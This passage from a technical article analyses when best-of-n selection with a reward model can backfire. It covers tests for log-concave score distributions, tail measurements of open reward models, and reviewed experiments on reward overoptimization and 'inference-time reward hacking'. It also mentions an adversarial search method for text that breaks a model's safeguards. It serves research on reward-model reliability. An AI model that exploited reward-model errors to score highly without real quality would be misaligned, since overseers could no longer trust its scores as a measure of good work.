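If V and X are independent and both have log-concave densities, the density of S is also log-concave. So if the density of S is not log-concave, at least one of these assumptions is false. We can't tell which one from this test alone, and the expected true value may still rise with the score. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and the error is independent of V and normal with standard deviation 0.3. The score density has two humps, so it isn't log-concave, but the expected true value still rises with the score because only the error's density has to be log-concave.

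A log-concave score density is even less informative. In the earlier example of jointly normal V and X with correlation −0.6, the score is normal, yet the expected true value falls as the score rises. If V is normal and independent of the error, a log-concave score density guarantees that m never falls, but we cannot confirm either assumption from scores alone.

Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so one should run the check on each prompt separately. Reward models may score all answers to one prompt higher than all answers to another. Pooling the prompts then produces a mixture that can fail to be log-concave even if the distribution for each prompt is log-concave.

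### A test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A histogram of scores is never perfectly smooth, so we need a test to tell whether a departure from log-concavity is real or just sampling noise. No one had proved that earlier tests kept to their stated rate of false alarms. Dunn and colleagues developed a test with such a proof, based on a general method called universal inference.

1. Split the scores at random into two halves, A and B.
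2. Fit any density p to half B, such as a smoothed histogram.
3. Among all log-concave densities, find the one that makes the scores in half A most likely. Call it q.
4. Multiply the ratios p(s)/q(s) over all scores s in half A. Call the product T, and reject log-concavity at level α if T is at least 1/α.

At the 5% level, T has to reach 20. To see why false alarms are rare, suppose the true density h is log-concave. Then q fits half A at least as well as h does, so T is at most the product of the ratios p(s)/h(s). Half B determined p before half A came into play, so each of these ratios has expectation

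∫ [p(s)/h(s)] h(s) ds ≤ 1

The product of independent ratios also has an expectation of at most 1, and a non-negative quantity with that property reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The argument works for any sample size and any choice of p, provided the scores are independent draws from one density. The average of several T's also has an expectation of at most 1, so one can average T over many random splits, or over many prompts to test whether all of them have log-concave scores.

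Dunn and colleagues fitted log-concave densities to 5,000 draws from an equal mixture of two normals with variance 1 and means 4 apart. The best log-concave fit was nearly flat between the two humps. Its average log-likelihood was −2.11 per observation, against −2.06 for the true density. If p were the true density, each observation would add about 0.05 to log T on average, and reaching T = 20 would take about 60 observations in half A, or 120 in all. In practice it takes more, because p is an estimate and q has the advantage of being fitted to half A itself.

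### Why departures in the tail escape the test

Hard selection depends on the highest scores, where the test is weakest. No test can detect a kind of output missing from its sample, as in the earlier example with one manipulative output in 10,000. The test sample should therefore be much larger than the n one plans to use.

Even an outlier that appears in the data may not count as evidence against log-concavity. Suppose one score in half A lies far above all the others, with no neighbour in half B. A smoothed histogram made from normal curves of width 0.3 gives a score 3 units beyond its last data point a factor of about e^(−50), which outweighs the evidence from every other observation. Any p keeps the false-alarm guarantee, so a heavy-tailed one, such as a fitted Student's t density, is a better choice.

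Dunn and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any departure from log-concavity if the true density has a finite mean and meets some regularity conditions, and if p is close enough to it. The KL divergence between the true density and p must be less than 1/200 of the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two densities are) between the true density and its best log-concave approximation. They point out that this depends mainly on p not underestimating the tails.

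Later tests let the sample grow until the evidence is clear, which suits reward models because scoring new outputs takes little compute. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) keeps a running measure of evidence whose expected value under log-concavity is at most 1 whenever one stops, so checking it after every new score does not raise the false-alarm rate. The test is conservative, but with enough data it detects departures from log-concavity. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) offers an alternative measure that varied much less from run to run in simulations with normal mixtures. The first test is still used, for example as an application in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025).

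### The tail measurements of 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models had heavy tails, which would make collapse possible. The models were a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. For Starling, they used one sample of 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and another of 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that the language model Llama 7B-chat generated after five random starting tokens.

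One of the tools was the Hill estimator. It divides each of the k highest scores by a cut-off, the score ranked k + 1, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a Pareto tail with index β, the result settles near 1/β. For a light tail, it falls towards zero as the cut-off rises.

On the Llama-generated sequences, the Starling scores looked roughly normal with a longer tail on the low side, and the Hill estimates did not settle on a steady value. Kwa and colleagues saw no evidence of a heavy tail. The results were less clear for the random sequences, whose scores had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The Hill estimate for these scores was about 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail, although a Pareto tail with index 5 would also give a steady value of 0.20.

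The Hill estimator has another problem with reward models, because it depends on where the scale's zero point is. Adding a constant to every score does not affect which outputs are chosen, but it changes the ratios between scores. Among 30,000 standard normal scores, about 40 exceed a cut-off of 3, and they give a Hill estimate of about 0.09. Subtracting 2 from every score raises the estimate to about 0.23 for the same 40 outputs. A single Hill estimate therefore means little unless it stays stable as the cut-off rises.

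Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring inputs. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding text that breaks a model's safeguards, with 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens. The best input scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of score. (Two signs in the paper's calculation are wrong, but the totals are right if the original model's average score is −0.33.) With the same divergence, a threshold rule could keep only the top 1 in about 630,000 outputs, which would raise the score far more. The search was not exhaustive, so inputs with much higher scores may exist.

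These measurements concern the tail of the score. If V and X are independent, they do carry over to the tail of the error, because for any level c

P(S > t + c) ≥ P(X > t) × P(V > c)

The score's upper tail is therefore at least as heavy as the error's, up to a constant factor and a shift. But an error with a light tail need not be log-concave, so the expected true value could still fall as the score rises through moderate values. The measurements also date from 2024 and cover two reward models, so they can't be used to predict the error of a different reward model today.

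### Using gold rewards to examine the error

With a gold reward for each of a random sample of outputs, one can examine the error more directly. Reward models and gold rewards often use different scales, so simply subtracting one from the other can be misleading. It is better to let r(v) be the average score of outputs with true value v, and write

S = r(V) + Z

If r never falls as v rises, and Z is independent of V with a log-concave density, then m never falls. The proof is the earlier one, with r(v₁) and r(v₂) in place of v₁ and v₂ in the four-point inequality.

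The first check is to plot the average score against the gold reward. If the average falls anywhere, the reward model gives worse outputs higher scores on average over that range. The next check is to plot the residuals, the scores minus this average, and see whether their spread changes with the gold reward. Selecting high scores is dangerous when the spread shrinks as quality rises. If the spread and shape look constant, the residuals can be pooled and tested for log-concavity.

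The check is simpler if the true value is only right or wrong. Take the density of scores among right answers and divide it by the density among wrong answers. The share of right answers at a given score never falls as the score rises if and only if this ratio never falls.

One easy mistake is to take the sample from the highest-scoring outputs. Among outputs with nearly the same score, a higher true value comes with a lower error, so V and X look strongly dependent even if they are independent in the whole population.

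Errors in the gold reward can make a reward model seem to underrate good outputs. Suppose the true value V and the reward model's error X are independent standard normals, the score is V + X, and the gold reward is V plus independent noise with variance 0.25. The average score then rises by only 0.8 for each point of gold reward, whereas it would rise by 1 if the gold reward had no noise.

The third mistake is to treat agreement between the reward model and the gold reward as accuracy. If both overrate long answers by the same amount, the error cancels when they are compared. This is a particular risk when the gold reward is itself a reward model.

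One can also estimate m directly from paired data by averaging the gold rewards of outputs with similar scores. This requires no assumptions about the error, but it covers only the scores in the sample. The residuals are still useful because they indicate what will happen under harder selection if their pattern continues beyond the sample.

### Reading a best-of-n curve

The remaining check is to run the selection rule and measure the result. If the error is independent and log-concave, the expected true value of the winner cannot fall as n grows. If this holds for every prompt, it also holds for the average over prompts. So if the average gold reward of the winners falls by more than sampling error can explain, then for some prompts the error depends on the true value, or is not log-concave, or both. Changing the scale doesn't help, because the same argument works for S = r(V) + Z. (It does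 assume that the gold reward tracks the true value.)

One need not draw a new set of candidates for every n. Score N outputs for a prompt once and rank them from lowest to highest. The output with rank i wins in a random subset of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate for each n up to N. When n is close to N, the estimate rests on very few outputs per prompt, so one needs many prompts. To judge a decline, resample whole prompts, because the points on the curve share the same outputs and their errors are correlated.

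If the highest-scoring outputs become worse on average than a random output, the error must depend on the true value, because independent error of any shape cannot cause this. A curve that levels off does not refute the assumptions, since log-concave errors with exponential tails produce the same pattern.

A decline that stays above the starting point does not reveal its cause. Return to the examiner who sometimes adds ten points by mistake. Let the true value and the ordinary error be independent standard normals, and let one paper in 100, chosen at random, receive the extra points. The expected true value of the winner is then:

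| n | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.06 |

With 25 candidates, usually none has received the extra points. With 250, typically two or three have, and the winner is only the best of those few. With 1,000, there are about ten to choose from, so the curve has recovered. The error is light-tailed and independent of quality throughout, but anyone who stopped measuring at n = 250 might wrongly conclude that the reward model penalises quality or has heavy-tailed errors.

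### The first curves and a theorem about their shape

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the first systematic best-of-n curves for reward models. They used one reward model as the gold standard, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and selected outputs by proxy score. As selection became stronger, the gold reward first rose and then fell, which cannot happen if the proxy's error is log-concave and independent of the gold reward.

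The error might depend on the true value, or it might be independent and light-tailed but not log-concave. Kwa and colleagues mention a third possible explanation for the curve, that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, have heavy-tailed errors even if the open models do not. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish the three.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a general theorem about such curves. They replace each score by its percentile u, which runs from 0 to 1. Let ρ(u) be the expected true value at that percentile, so that ρ is the value curve on a different horizontal scale. The winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the best-of-n curve is

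F(n) = ∫₀¹ ρ(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du

The theorem assumes that the true value is bounded and non-negative. It also assumes that stronger selection strictly shifts relative likelihood towards higher scores, and that the derivative of the log density with respect to the strength of selection strictly increases with the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions on selection. Under these assumptions, F either is monotonic or has exactly one turning point. The theorem therefore allows F to rise throughout, although the paper describes reward hacking as inevitable.

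The theorem is false as stated. The curve in the table above changes direction twice, at about n = 25 and again between 200 and 250. The true values behind it are unbounded, but capping them at −5 and 5 and then adding 5 meets the theorem's conditions and barely changes the curve's shape. A corollary in the paper would even imply steady improvement here, because the expected true value rises with the score at both ends of the range.

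The gap is in how Khalaf and colleagues use a result by Karlin. Roughly, if a fixed function of u changes sign once, its average under a suitable family of densities changes sign at most once as the parameter varies. They apply this to the product of ρ(u) and the derivative of the log density, but that product changes with n, so it is not a fixed function.

For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if ρ rises to a single peak and then falls. For any level c, ρ(u) − c then changes sign at most twice. The densities nuⁿ⁻¹ satisfy the determinant conditions of every order that Schoenberg's and Karlin's theory requires, so F(n) − c also changes sign at most twice, and in the same order. F therefore cannot fall and then rise again.

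The difference matters for HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing n. From a calibration sample with true rewards, it looks for the n at which the slope of the curve is zero:

∫₀¹ ρ(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

If the curve has one peak, solving this equation finds it. In the example with the extra ten points, the equation also holds at the bottom of the dip, so a search could return the worst n above about 10. Plotting the whole curve avoids this mistake.

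### What their experiments measured

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true reward. They then built a faulty proxy by reversing the order of the best outputs, with the reversed portion ranging from the top 5% to the top 20%. As n increased, the true reward of best-of-n winners rose and then fell. Because the experimenters introduced the fault themselves, the result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about real reward models.

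They also tested Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities that increase with the score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With a well-chosen setting, it improved the expected reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50, even when only the top 5% were reversed.

In another experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used imperfect proxies. The gold reward was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, either with correct labels or with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human raters, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold reward peaked and then declined, and a good choice of n or of the softness of the selection avoided the loss. When a proxy conflicted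 with the gold reward throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

The setup yields about ten million pairs of proxy and gold scores, with thousands for every prompt, which is enough to estimate the residuals separately for each prompt. Doing so would help distinguish an error that depends on the gold score from one whose distribution has the wrong shape. The gold scores come from a model, AlpacaRM, so the results concern agreement with that model, and agreement with people may differ.

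### Curves with verifiable answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided that weakness by using problems with known answers, so the true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They generated up to 512 answers per problem with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and mainly used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among them. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

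They also tried a remedy based on the idea that a reward model is reliable on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so a large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. They subtracted a multiple of that error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

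| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell from its peak on all three sets, and the 95% intervals for the peak and the final value do not overlap on any of them. The highest point of a noisy curve tends to overstate the true peak, so the 3-point drop on MATH-500 is the least certain. The drops of nearly 8 and more than 15 points on the other two sets are too large to explain this way. For this reward model on these problems, the error cannot be both log-concave and independent of whether the answer is correct.

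If a single random answer on BIG-Bench Hard is correct more than 1.7% of the time, then best-of-512 does worse on that benchmark than no selection, which is impossible under independence.

The penalty reduced the decline on every set, which suggests that many of the damaging errors occur on unusual answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model, so the reward model's ranking was harmful there. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, so the penalty also helped on problems outside its training set. When the network predicted random features, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's features.

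The improvement doesn't show whether the errors depend on correctness. A penalty on unusual answers would also help if those answers received large bonuses whether or not they were correct, as with the examiner's extra ten points. Comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem would distinguish the two cases. If the error is independent of correctness, the two score distributions differ only by a shift. If high scores are more common among incorrect answers than such a shift allows, the error depends on correctness.
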